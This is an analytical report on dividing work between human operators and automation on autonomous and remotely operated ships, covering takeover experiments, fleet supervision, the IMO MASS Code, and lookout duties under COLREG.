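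Next, the designer has to add up the operator's work. If checking each vessel the system reports takes half a minute, the total is 22.5 minutes, a quarter of the passage. The vessels won't arrive evenly, so the operator can fall behind even though the average workload looks manageable. If five boats leave a harbour together just as the operator starts a two-minute radio call, the operator will finish checking the fifth 4.5 minutes later. A boat first detected 2 miles away and closing at 20 knots would by then be half a mile from the ship.

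Having the system refer only doubtful vessels to the operator may not reduce the operator's load. If the system refers one vessel in five, the operator judges nine vessels instead of 45. However, an operator who has not followed the traffic may need two minutes to understand the surroundings before making the same half-minute judgement. The nine judgements would then take 22.5 minutes, as long as the 45 checks, and the operator would know less about the other 36 vessels.

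Keeping people's workload manageable conflicts with making teamwork feasible, because the system has to use explanations and displays to make up for the knowledge people lose, and these take time to read.

The timing of the questions creates another conflict. The system could hold its questions until the operator is free, to avoid interrupting a radio call. That makes the teamwork smoother, but other vessels keep moving during the delay. If the system presents each question immediately and requires an answer, the operator can't deal with the most dangerous vessel first. An operator who can see the whole queue and choose from it has more freedom, but managing the queue takes some time.

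Neither arrangement helps when the system misses a boat altogether, because the system then produces no report or question. At 2 misses in 100, it would miss about one small boat every three passages. If the operator also searched the camera images, and the operator and the system missed boats independently, both would miss the same boat about once in 33 passages. But that search would take most of the operator's attention for an hour and a half, which is well beyond the half-hour limit if little turned up.

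Following the principle that machines should monitor people, the operator could keep the lookout and mark each vessel on the screen, while the system compared the marks with its own contacts. The system would alert the operator to any contact left unmarked, and a mark without a contact would reveal a boat that the system had missed. This would keep the operator occupied throughout and aware of the traffic when a decision was needed. The arrangement would have to be tested with real operators, who might start marking whatever the system had already found. The system should therefore hide its contacts until the operator has had a chance to look, except when a vessel is dangerously close.

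This arrangement takes up all of the operator's time, so the owner would need someone else to look after any other ships during the passage. Frizell and Weir's alternative is to automate the lookout completely and accept occasional misses. That would free the operator, but the owner would have to either persuade the authority that one undetected boat in every three passages was acceptable or buy a much better system.

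Making the allocation deliberately means choosing between these options before ordering the equipment. But an early decision can leave the operator with too little freedom when the traffic differs from what was expected. The owner could fix in advance which changes the operator may make during a passage, such as slowing down or calling in a colleague. But if the owner has already bought a detection system that sends only symbols ashore, the operator has no images to search. Feigh and Pritchett write that when a redesign costs too much, the organisation tends to try to deal with the problem through procedures and training.

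## What the evidence shows about people and machines in these roles

Procedures and training can make up for a poor division of work only if people are able to do the tasks they are given. A designer who makes an operator the supervisor assumes the operator will notice trouble, take control in time and then handle the ship well, while giving collision avoidance to software assumes it will cope with the traffic it meets. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions in simulators, and owners are testing others at sea, but many of the figures people cite are still expert judgement.

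### Taking control of a ferry

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in which 32 people supervised a virtual copy of the passenger ferry milliAmpere2. NTNU built the 8.4-metre ferry to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Sixteen participants were licensed navigators, and the other sixteen regularly played video games.

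The ferry crossed the canal by itself at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the software slowed the ferry to a stop to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat doing about 5 knots. The software could not deal with two boats at once, so the operator had to press a button to take control and then steer clear with a joystick to avoid a collision.

Operators watched the screens for either 5 or 30 minutes, then had either 20 or 60 seconds to take control. They supervised one ferry in light traffic or three in heavy traffic, and the system either warned them of the danger or did not.

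Operators took control before the collision in every trial when they had 60 seconds, but their success rate varied widely when they had 20.

| Given 20 seconds | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | 75% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only a handful of trials, so the zero could easily have been higher with a few more people. Still, the pattern matters for RBAT, which lets an owner count an operator's own observation as a safeguard separate from an alarm. In this simulator, when the danger developed in 20 seconds, that safeguard worked most of the time with one ferry and never with three, but it always worked when the operator had a minute. An owner who counts an operator's observation as a safeguard should therefore have to state how fast the danger can develop.

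The zero also adds some data to the SAFEMASS risk studies for EMSA. In those studies, Øie and colleagues warned, based on expert judgement, that an operator might miss a danger to one ship while looking at another. They had cargo ships in mind, however, and the data come from a small ferry in a canal.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger experiment behind these results, so the two papers are one body of evidence. Each participant first had a handover, in which the automation detected the danger and passed over control, and then a takeover, in which the participant had to spot the danger. These resemble passive and active supervision, but the comparison is imperfect. The handover came first, so participants may have learned from it. They also watched the screens in both cases,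 whereas a passive supervisor on a real shift would be doing something else.

### In time, but too close

Operators can press the button in time and still take control too close to another boat. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate if the ferry was still more than about 15 metres (the combined length of the two craft) from both boats when the operator took control. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of an adequate takeover at 69% when operators had 60 seconds to take over and 20% when they had 20 seconds. Nobody given 60 seconds was late, but a boat was already too close in almost a third of those cases.

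The operators did less well after taking control. The modelled chance of adequate steering after a takeover was only 12%, compared with 75% for inadequate steering and 13% for failure. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the operator took control, and three more ended in one afterwards. The standard for adequate steering was strict, because operators had to keep clear of both boats and describe their plan for doing so in an interview. Some of the inadequate cases may have been harmless, since boats often pass close to each other in a narrow canal.

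The experiment found no significant difference between the navigators and the gamers, but this is weak evidence that a licence is unnecessary. With 32 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the task was to move a small, slow ferry with a joystick. An 80-metre cargo ship takes much longer to respond, and its operator may have to talk to pilots, apply the collision rules to several ships and judge what another officer is about to do.

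### How long a takeover takes

The ferry results support Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate of under a minute for a remote operator, but only for the time taken to press the button. The participants were also already at the controls and had no other work. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on AI for hazard detection at sea, cites experiments by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels. The experiments suggest that taking over requires more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

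Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, treated an ordinary merchant ship as if it were autonomous. From the master's point of view it nearly is, because it runs without the master until a junior officer calls for help. The researchers asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The answers averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes otherwise, and the longest were 10 and 30 minutes respectively.

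The masters then recalled particular calls. In their most stressful one, they needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes available. Because these are averages, some masters may still have had less time than they needed. The longest time a master gave for an emergency, ten minutes, would have exceeded the average time available. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

The respondents answered from memory, and their answers include the time taken to walk to the bridge, which an operator in a remote centre doesn't have to do. The answers are more relevant to a ship whose crew sleeps while the software keeps watch. Judging by the survey, Rødseth and Wennersberg's 20 minutes for such a crew seems cautious for an emergency, but not for a routine call.

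| Who takes over | What the time covers | Time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator (Rødseth and Wennersberg) | Understanding the situation and taking control | Probably under 1 minute | Expert judgement |
| Operator of an automated inland vessel (Shyshova and colleagues) | Taking control in a simplified scenario | More than 20 seconds | Experiment |
| Ferry operator (Cheng and colleagues) | Pressing the button before a collision | Within 60 seconds in every trial with that limit | Simulator experiment |
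| Ship's master (Wróbel and colleagues) | Reaching the bridge and understanding the situation | 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency, 10 at most | Recollection |

The figures measure different things, so they cannot be used interchangeably. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) treats robust tests and standardised assessment procedures as a foundation for this research. An authority could start by asking every owner to state when timing starts and stops, and what the operator was doing beforehand.

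In the masters' survey, 27 of 37 masters found the junior officer's handover effective in the most stressful cases. Only 18 found the bridge alarms and messages effective, and 11 called the alarms ineffective. A remote operator who takes over from software has no officer to ask and gets only alarms and messages, the less helpful of the two. Designers who rely on passive supervision should therefore test what the operator understands after reading an alert, as well as whether the operator hears it.

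Nobody mentioned fire when the researchers asked why masters were usually called to the bridge. It came up only when they asked about the most stressful call. A designer who lists handovers by asking mariners what normally happens could therefore miss fire too.

### More ships for each operator

Measurements so far suggest that operators cope less well when they have more ships to supervise. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, ferry operators failed to take control in time in about 6% of cases with one ferry and 31% with three, averaged over the different time limits and warnings. But the operators with three ferries also had fifteen other boats to watch, while those with one ferry had fewer than ten, so some of the difference may come from the heavier traffic.

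*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis at Leiden University, describes a study of 13 participants in three groups, who monitored one, three or six vessels. Those with three or six felt less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload than those with one. This evidence is weak because each group had only four or five people and the participants reported their own awareness. It can't show whether monitoring six ships is worse than monitoring three, or where a safe limit lies.

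In the ferry experiment the operator always needed to take over, so it could not show how often operators take over unnecessarily. Suppose, for illustration, that three ships have ten encounters each during a four-hour watch, and the software handles 29 of the 30 well. An operator who steps in every time will catch the bad one but, at five minutes per encounter, will spend two and a half hours steering. An operator who steps in only twice will spend ten minutes but may miss the bad one. An operator who never trusts the software can score perfectly on safety for one ship while leaving the other two unattended, so any study of fleet supervision needs to count both missed takeovers and unnecessary ones.

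Owners have meanwhile been gradually raising the number of vessels each operator supervises. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes how Massterly, a Norwegian company that operates ships from shore, won approval for one vessel in July 2025, moved to two per operator in October and began a trial with three in February 2026. This approach is sensible, but bridge crews remained on board during the trial, and on one ship they helped maintain situational awareness. The trial can show whether the work fits into a shift, but not what would have happened without the crews, unless somebody recorded each time they noticed or corrected something the operator had missed.

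In late May 2026, researchers and companies in the European SEAMLESS project demonstrated how to supervise several vessels in the Oslofjord. According to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information, and the screens change to a full view when a ship has a problem. If several ships have problems at once, another remote crew takes over responsibility. That second crew has not been following the ship, so the handover calculation also has to include the time it needs to catch up. A successful demonstration shows that the arrangement can work, but measuring how often it fails takes many more hours of operation.

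Moving work ashore has gone further in practice with machinery than with navigation. SINTEF reports that one chief engineer ashore already oversees three ships that have no chief engineer on board. Man and Persson find that research on remote centres tends to neglect engine-room work, and that much of it is still conceptual or based on simulation. If the owners of these three ships have kept records of faults and response times, they may now have better evidence on this arrangement than the published research does.

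### Quiet watches

The longer watch in the ferry experiment lasted 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge said people can keep their attention on a display where little happens. Veitch and colleagues found that the longer watch made people more bored, but that this had only minor effects on how well they performed.

Among operators with 20 seconds who managed to take control, none of those who had watched for 5 minutes kept a good distance from both boats, but half of those who had watched for 30 minutes did. With 60 seconds, the shares were 25% and 33%. Boredom is unlikely to improve steering, so these differences are probably due to chance, and the groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

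The design also left out the failures that are most likely on a long watch. Cheng and colleagues required participants to keep monitoring the screens and made sure they could see and hear the request to take over. They therefore excluded two errors from their own list, not watching regularly and not noticing the alarm. This made the experiment easier to interpret, but the results don't show what happens when an operator has dozed off, left the desk or silenced an alarm after a dozen false ones.

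A two-week crossing contains 672 half-hours. An operator who works in shifts won't sit through all of them, but will return to the same quiet screens day after day, sometimes at night. Participants in an experiment know that something is going to happen, while a remote operator who has had three uneventful months has good reason to expect that nothing will.

Short sessions are therefore more useful for ruling out an allocation than for supporting one. If alert people who expect trouble cannot manage three ferries with 20 seconds and no warning, tired people who expect nothing are unlikely to do better. Success in the same conditions is a best case, so an owner can use it to show that a takeover is possible but needs other evidence that it is dependable in the fourth week.

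The small sample also limits what the experiment can show. Even if all 32 participants had been given a minute and had taken control in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that people fail less than once in a hundred takeovers, researchers would need about 300 takeovers in a row without a failure. Laboratories are unlikely to run that many if each session begins with a realistic watch.

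The owner of a remote centre could test this more cheaply by sending operators unannounced test alerts during ordinary shifts, while a colleague looks after the real ships. The owner could then record how long each operator takes to understand the problem and respond. A year of such tests would give better evidence of how operators perform in their fourth week than another half-hour experiment with students or visiting navigators.

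### Predicted errors and reported trust

Much of the remaining literature on remote operators consists of predictions. Zhang and colleagues screened 213 records, published between 2015 and March 2025, and kept 100 studies. Their synthesis found that people's unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This fits the ferry results and common sense, but it is based on where analysts place errors rather than on counts of errors that operators made on working ships. Analysts also look hardest at handovers and emergencies, so the quiet hours in between may seem safer than they are.

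*Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025, University of Southampton) applied SHERPA, a method for predicting human error, to a remote centre running an environmental survey. The analyst divides the work into small steps and identifies the typical errors the design could provoke at each one, such as skipping a check or choosing the wrong item. Lynch aimed to find errors before the system had users or even existed. Such a prediction is enough for a designer to fix a confusing screen, but an authority can't use it to estimate how often operators will make the mistake.

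Lynch also drew on a real accident, the crash of an uncrewed military aircraft, and compared what happened during the landing attempt with what was supposed to happen. This is a promising source of evidence for shipping because operators of uncrewed aircraft have already spent years supervising vehicles they can't feel or hear. But a pilot in trouble on landing has seconds to act, while a ship's operator may have minutes and more traffic to think about.

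Hazard analysts have paid less attention to the link between ship and shore than one might expect. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) cites one review in which STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to that link, and another in which only two studies dealt with communication with a remote centre. RBAT is an exception, because its users have to state when the centre must step in and what information it needs to do so.

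*Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports on an NTNU study that found twelve reasons why captains and mates on Norwegian ships have little confidence in automation, with technical safety among their concerns. People who know ships well can point designers to real weaknesses, but neither their doubts nor an owner's enthusiasm measures how the ships perform.

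Trust affects the allocation of control mainly by changing what operators do. Too little trust can lead them to intervene when they shouldn't (Song, 2025, *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency*), and too much can lead them to stop checking. Lynch interviewed people who operate such vessels about what shapes their trust, and used the answers to write principles for design and training. One group of principles aims to help operators develop expectations of the automation. Knowing that the ferry's software can handle one boat but not two gives an operator a reason to watch for a second boat, which a general level of confidence in the software does not.

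### How well the software navigates

The share of accidents that involve human error doesn't show that software would do better, though advocates of automation often start from it. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates of 89% to 96% for collisions, and Song cites an analysis of European accident reports that gives 83.5%. These figures include accidents that people helped to cause but not those that people prevented, perhaps by noticing that an instrument was wrong or that another ship had misunderstood the rules. A fair comparison would put software and mariners in the same encounters and count the failures of both.

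Developers often compare new software with older software instead. Song tested a ship path planner with an explicit model of the collision rules against a basic planner without one. In simulated encounters with one other vessel, the basic planner collided when overtaking and when meeting head-on, and it followed the rules in only 25% of cases. The new planner followed them in every case and avoided the collisions, but it took longer routes.

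Song also varied how much weight the planner gave to the rules. In a simulated encounter with several vessels, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 made the ship turn earlier and keep farther away. Raising it to 1 made little further difference. Choosing the weight means deciding how much delay to accept for extra distance. An officer on a conventional ship decides this in each encounter, but with this planner a programmer decides part of it before the voyage begins. Whoever allocates the decision to software should know that.

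These results show that the new planner is better than a weak one, but not that it is as good as an officer. Song gave the other vessels set speeds and directions, so they did not respond to the autonomous ship, which was a small model with a passing distance of 3 metres as its threshold for action. Song acknowledges that the planner is short-sighted and that a chain of encounters may need software that plans further ahead.

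A planner can also avoid only what the sensors have detected. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a study in which four experienced mariners monitored a collision-avoidance system that explained its manoeuvres by contrasting them with alternatives. Such explanations could help an operator judge a proposed turn, and four people are enough for early feedback on the idea. But the simulation gave the system the exact position of every other vessel and left out the risk of running aground. The study therefore could not test the case that worries designers most, in which the explanation is clear but omits a vessel the sensors missed, such as a small wooden boat.

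An owner needs separate figures for how often the system fails to detect a vessel and how often it makes a bad decision after detecting one. Detection failures must be measured with real cameras and radar in rain, glare and waves, using boats that show up poorly on radar. A simulator that gives the software a list of positions can measure only the bad decisions.

*Foundation models on the bridge* proposes using vision-language models, which interpret images together with text, to recognise hazards in camera images from their meaning and choose a safe manoeuvre. For example, a conventional detector may report a flag on a small boat as part of the boat, while a vision-language model might recognise that the flag warns of divers in the water. Such a model could also serve as an independent supervisor, since it works on a different principle from a radar-based planner. The aim is to let one operator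 supervise several vessels, but the tests covered only one. These models have improved quickly since December 2025, so a test of that year's versions is a poor guide to what an owner could install now.

### Experience at sea

Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that surveys the seabed, worked at sea from April 2025 with a support vessel nearby so that people could see what it was doing. Marine Technology News' *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* (2025) reports that its owner, Reach Subsea, received a permit in October 2025 to operate it without the support vessel. By May 2026 it was inspecting offshore installations in British waters, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026).

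Workboat365 quotes a company statement that its people have "proved" that the vessel is at least as safe as manned ones and that its operators have at least as good situational awareness. Six months with one vessel can't prove that. Suppose a conventional vessel of this kind has a serious accident once in 50 years on average. It would have a 99% chance of getting through six months without one, and a vessel ten times as dangerous would still have a chance of about 90%. The company may well be right, but records of near misses, late responses and corrections by the support vessel would be much better evidence than the absence of an accident.

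Operators control the vessel remotely, so the experience also provides more evidence about people than about software. It supports the claim that a shore crew can do this work in these waters, but it is less informative about a cargo ship that navigates by itself and occasionally requests help.

Experience with offshore survey vessels does not carry over easily to rivers. MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, analysed remote navigation on inland waterways and concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as a mode that holds a safe position or track automatically. Its main concern was a total loss of the data connection. This is a risk analysis, not a trial, but the reasoning is sound, because a barge that loses its link in a river bend lacks the room to drift that a survey vessel may have far offshore.

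In dynamic positioning, a long-established technique, a computer runs the thrusters to keep a vessel in place, for example beside an oil platform, while an operator on board watches and steps in if necessary. Because this division of work already exists, moving the operator ashore may show more clearly how distance from the ship affects an operator. In 2025 Kongsberg Maritime announced a pilot project that would move this operator from the offshore vessel *Normand Sentinel* to a centre on land, with two vessels in the first phase.

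The company presents the pilot project as a way to gain flexibility and recruit more widely. The project could also show how losing the direct sight, sound and feel of the vessel affects how quickly operators notice a failing thruster, a question the ferry experiment left open. If the software, vessel and work stay the same and only the operator's location changes, any difference in speed must come largely from that loss.

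## Who holds which function under the MASS Code and on real ships

If Kongsberg Maritime's pilot project on the *Normand Sentinel* goes ahead as planned, the vessel's computer will keep position, an operator on land will have authority to override it, and the master will be responsible for the result. Each of the three could fairly be said to hold the function of keeping position.

In RBAT, an agent holds a control action only if it performs that action. This definition is enough to work out what happens when the agent fails, but an investigator also wants to know who could have stepped in and who must explain why nobody did.

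Conventional ships divide functions in the same way. A helmsman steers, the officer of the watch can order a different course, and the master remains responsible even while asleep. This works partly because all three are people on the same ship. The helmsman can question a strange order, and the officer can call the master to the bridge. An operator ashore can override software only while the link works, and the software may give no sign that anything is wrong.

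IMO defines overriding in the MASS Code as taking over functions under autonomous or remote operation. An operator ashore can therefore override software, and someone on board can override the operator.

Several parties can also be responsible for the same function. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation, while the companies that develop, deploy or operate the software should be accountable for its performance and reliability. Liability for damage is a separate question. According to IMO's report of the session that adopted the Code, one state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability for the more autonomous ships. Under strict liability, an owner pays even if nobody proves fault. The adopted preamble doesn't mention it.

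### The master

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not mandatory, so an owner has to follow it only if the flag state makes it a condition of approval. It covers cargo ships, so it excludes both of DNV's test ferries. It applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function separately, even if people on board handle the rest.

Every ship under the Code has a human master, whatever the mode of operation. The master needs the means to intervene and should receive alerts at all times. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. A new master should get enough time to understand the situation before taking command.

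The master may work in a remote centre, but IMO wants the master on the ship if anyone else is on board. An owner who keeps two deckhands aboard for mooring therefore also needs a master there, which removes much of the saving from moving the bridge ashore.

Read literally, this rule also covers people the ship has rescued from the water, even if the ship had no crew and so has no master on board to look after them. The Code expects rescued people to be able to talk to the remote centre. A technician on board to repair a pump raises a similar problem. Flag states will have to decide whom the rule covers.

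The Code also leaves open whether one master can be responsible for several ships at once. An IMO working group had raised the possibility, and Britain returned to it in a 2025 draft submission, available on the website of the Council of the EU. The question is hard to separate from that of delegation, because a master with ten ships would have to delegate nearly everything. The committee decided that the Code needed no separate provisions on delegating the master's duties "at this stage".

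Navigation software may draw up a voyage plan or propose changes to it, but the master must still check and approve the plan before the software can use it. The software then follows the route within allowed deviation limits and alerts the master if circumstances call for a departure from the plan.

How much the software decides therefore depends on how wide those limits are. Suppose the ship may stray up to 2 miles either side of its route. The software can steer it 1 mile off the route to pass a fishing boat, but the master must decide whether to go 3 miles off to avoid a fleet. If the owner widens the limits to 5 miles, the software can make that decision too, although the allocation table may not change.

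### Remote operators and the watch

Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those in STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, as well as training in remote operation. They may keep a watch from shore, alone or together with crew on board. An owner shouldn't give them any task they can't carry out safely from the remote operations centre.

IMO also wants watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, which is hard to achieve when the job consists of waiting for an alarm. An authority could reasonably ask an owner what the operator does between alarms.

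A flag state may treat a remote centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge or engine room, so that the existing watchkeeping rules can apply there. One delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of remote centres to decide this, and wanted to wait for evidence from ships in operation. IMO reports that the working group kept the provision. Without this provision, owners would need another way to satisfy rules written for officers on a bridge.

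### Writing the allocation down

The ConOps is the basis for every step of the approval. At the preliminary design stage, the owner also submits a task allocation summary, which describes how people and systems divide the work in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should focus on the expected control actions and allow the authority to judge the operators' workload and what help they will get.

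The record attached to the ship's safety certificate then shows the allocation in a grid, with a row for each function and mode of operation in each phase of the voyage. The entries below are invented.

| Voyage phase | Function | Mode | Who performs it, and where | Who supervises it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Collision avoidance | Autonomous | Navigation system, on board | Operator, remote centre |
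| Open sea | Collision avoidance | Remote | Operator, remote centre | Separate warning system, on board |

This grid is probably the most useful part of the Code for establishing who does what, because a port inspector or an accident investigator can look it up. However, it has no column for who can override each function, and an owner can list functions as broad as "navigation". Finer detail has to come from the task allocation summary.

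When the ship or its operation changes, the owner has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. IMO's example is a remote centre that is approved for one ship and takes on a second. A footnote in the Code refers owners to several assessment methods, including STPA and the EU's tool, RBAT.

### Leaving the envelope

Each system should be able to detect whether it is within its limits. A ship that enters a fallback state should notify its crew and remote operators. Depending on the risk, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. If none of them is enough, contingency plans apply.

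Software has to be able to carry out some of this alone, because fallback states have to work when the link has failed. The ship should also be able to enter a fallback state if somebody has compromised the remote centre. In that case the ship shouldn't act on the operator's commands, so the owner needs a way to cut the centre off and, if possible, a second place from which to take control.

The Code is not quite consistent in how it uses the term "fallback". Its definition applies the term only to a ship that can't stay within its operational envelope, but the chapter on system design also uses it for a system that keeps running at reduced performance. Owners should follow the definition, because otherwise a minor fault could be recorded as an emergency.

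### What flag states decide

| Question | What the Code provides | What the flag state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Can people keep watch from ashore? | Qualified remote operators may do so | Whether the centre counts as part of the bridge or engine room |
| How many people does the ship need? | A manning document for the ship, and one for the centre for each ship it operates | The numbers |
| Can one centre run several ships? | Yes, with a plan for watches and other tasks | Whether to approve the plan |
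| Which tasks have to stay on board? | Those that operators can't do safely from ashore | Which tasks these are, and any others |
| Which chapters on particular functions apply? | All of them in full by default | Which ones to waive |

A centre that runs ships under three flags needs all three states to approve the same watchkeeping plan. If one state accepts ten ships per operator and another only three, the centre might have to apply the stricter limit to all its ships or assign ships under different flags to separate operators. A centre outside the flag state is also harder for that state to inspect. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* lists such centres among the issues for the group to consider.

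Coastal states, whose waters the ship enters, also have a say. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* raises the question of whether the Code conforms to the law of the sea, partly because the draft resolution urged coastal states to let these ships in. In the adopted resolution, IMO urges governments to facilitate safe operation but allows additional measures in their own jurisdictions. A coastal state might therefore want people on board for a port approach that the flag state had approved without them.

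IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for a mandatory code. In December 2026, the committee is due to start work on an experience-building phase, in which states and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. Drafting of the mandatory version follows in 2028. It is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested that the code enter into force in 2036.

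The delegations may be right, since the working group had no time in May to discuss how the experience-building phase should work. The committee also postponed to that phase a Saudi proposal for the Code to cover how people and automation interact. To help with that, reports from ships should include late takeovers and corrections by people on board, as well as accidents.

### Keeping a lookout with sensors

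Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (COLREG) requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times. The lookout must use sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the circumstances to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. The rule doesn't specify who must keep the lookout.

Ships under the Code must comply with COLREG. IMO asks for a navigation system that maintains "adequate situational awareness", which includes monitoring all the information needed for safe navigation, analysing the situation and predicting how it will develop. The chapter on navigation doesn't mention sight or hearing.

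On a strict reading of Rule 5, sight and hearing are human senses, so a person has to look and listen, though perhaps through a camera and a microphone. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, provides some precedent for relayed senses, since it normally requires ships with fully enclosed bridges to carry equipment that lets the officer hear sound signals from outside. An officer still does the listening, so this precedent supports using an operator at a screen more than it supports using software.

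On a purposive reading, the appraisal is what counts, so a system that detects light and sound and interprets them correctly keeps a lookout. I don't think a voluntary code can settle this, because it can't amend a treaty. A court may have to decide after a collision.

The purposive reading fits the rule's aim better, but it sets a high standard, because a camera counts as a lookout only if a person or system interprets its images.

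The phrase "all available means" could also count against an owner. If the ship has an infrared camera but the software uses only radar, the lookout is incomplete. An operator who could have looked at the camera images in fog, but was busy with nine other ships, is arguably also an available means that the ship didn't use.

The lookout duty applies at all times, including when the link to the remote operator fails. If the operator keeps the lookout, the ship has none until the link returns. If software on board keeps it, the lookout continues, but nobody notices what the software misses. Another collision rule holds the owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting a lookout, so they remain responsible when sensors do the watching.

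An authority can test part of this without waiting for a court ruling. For example, it could sound a fog signal from a boat that the radar can't detect, and check whether the system picks up the signal, works out roughly where it came from and slows the ship.

### Three projects compared

In June 2026, four companies agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for an ore carrier of 325,000 tonnes deadweight. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passages. The shipowner, Polaris Shipping, will analyse how its ships operate and how quickly crews respond. Avikus will define what the navigation system must do, its parent company HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will work out changes to the ship, and ABS will review safety and look for conflicts with the rules. The study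 will produce a technical publication, so no ship is operating this way yet.

The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that Avikus's navigation support system has type approval from DNV and comes as standard on new HD Hyundai ships. The approval is for a system that supports officers, so it doesn't show that the system can work without them.

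Kongsberg's onshore bridge is for ships with nobody aboard. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes vessels that navigate themselves and notify navigators on shore when they need support, while one shore crew monitors several vessels. The May 2026 demonstration in the Oslofjord tested this kind of supervision.

The Norwegian ships in service are more conventional. The table combines Massterly's three-vessel trial, which kept bridge crews on board, with the three ships that share a chief engineer on land. The two groups may not be the same ships. Entries in italics are inferred from who is on board.

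| Function | Polaris ore carrier (planned) | Kongsberg's onshore bridge (demonstrated) | Norwegian ships (in service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout | Software while the bridge is empty, *officers otherwise* | Software, with a shore crew monitoring | *Bridge crew*, with an operator ashore supervising |
| Collision avoidance | Software while the bridge is empty, *officers otherwise* | Software, with shore navigators when it needs support | *Bridge crew able to act at any time* |
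| Engine monitoring | *Engineers on board* | *Sensors and staff ashore* | One chief engineer ashore for three ships |
| Fire response | *Crew on board* | *Fixed systems, staff ashore and outside responders* | *Crew on board* |
| Mooring | *Crew on board* | *Machinery, or people on the quay* | *Crew on board* |

The public descriptions mostly cover navigation, but having people aboard matters most for handling fires and mooring. The ore carrier keeps its crew for both, so the change is smaller than the phrase "unmanned bridge" suggests.

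Leaving the bridge unattended still affects other functions, because the officer on watch also answers the radio and responds to fire alarms. Under the Code, an alarm that nobody acknowledges should set off a second one at the control stations and throughout the ship. The second alarm would wake the crew, but some minutes after an officer at the panel would have responded. The designers should therefore include fire response in the study, even though nobody plans to automate it.

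On an uncrewed ship, the Code calls for fire detection in every space with a fire risk, and for separate means of detecting a fire and confirming it. This would help with the overheating cable behind a panel if somebody had recognised the space as a risk. The operator should also be able to control each active fire protection system from the control station. Fires that the fixed systems can't handle are left to outside responders, who may be hours away.

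Engine monitoring may have moved ashore before navigation because an engineer can read a temperature just as well from land, although someone still has to be on board to replace a broken pump.

A function can also split in ways the table doesn't show. Haagensen reports that Ocean Infinity's shore staff support survey ships with small crews by remotely controlling survey equipment and observing marine mammals. Lookout duties can therefore be divided between people ashore, who watch for marine mammals, and an officer on the bridge, who watches for other ships.

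Japan is also running trials. According to IMO, the second stage of its MEGURI2040 programme uses four vessels and two remote centres, and aims to prepare the technology, rules and operations for commercial use.

### Should a person make every safety-critical decision?

Frizell and Weir come close to this view when they recommend keeping the operator in control with help from software, though they would also accept automating a complete task. Some delegations at IMO wanted effective human oversight in every mode of operation, which is a weaker demand because an overseer doesn't have to make each decision.

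Good arguments support the stricter view. Avoiding a collision can mean choosing between risks to different people, and only a person can answer for such a choice. Someone who makes all the decisions also stays in practice and knows the traffic when an untested situation arises, and it is always clear who must act.

People can make every decision only if someone is always available in time. When an uncrewed ship loses its communications link, nobody can make decisions for it, but under the Code it should still be able to enter a fallback state. Requiring a human decision every time would therefore rule out uncrewed ships. Even conventional ships don't meet that requirement, since their emergency generators start automatically after a blackout.

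The argument for having a person decide is stronger for some functions than for others. Releasing carbon dioxide into an engine room can put out a fire, but it can also kill a technician working there. If anyone might be inside, a person should make that decision, even if it takes a few minutes longer. When two ships are at risk of colliding, the same delay could cause the collision.

### Should automation hold control inside a verified envelope?

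Rødseth and Wennersberg call this constrained autonomy and argue for it, and Kongsberg's onshore bridge works in a similar way. Under this arrangement, people don't have to keep long watches over software that rarely needs intervention, and the authority has defined limits to test.

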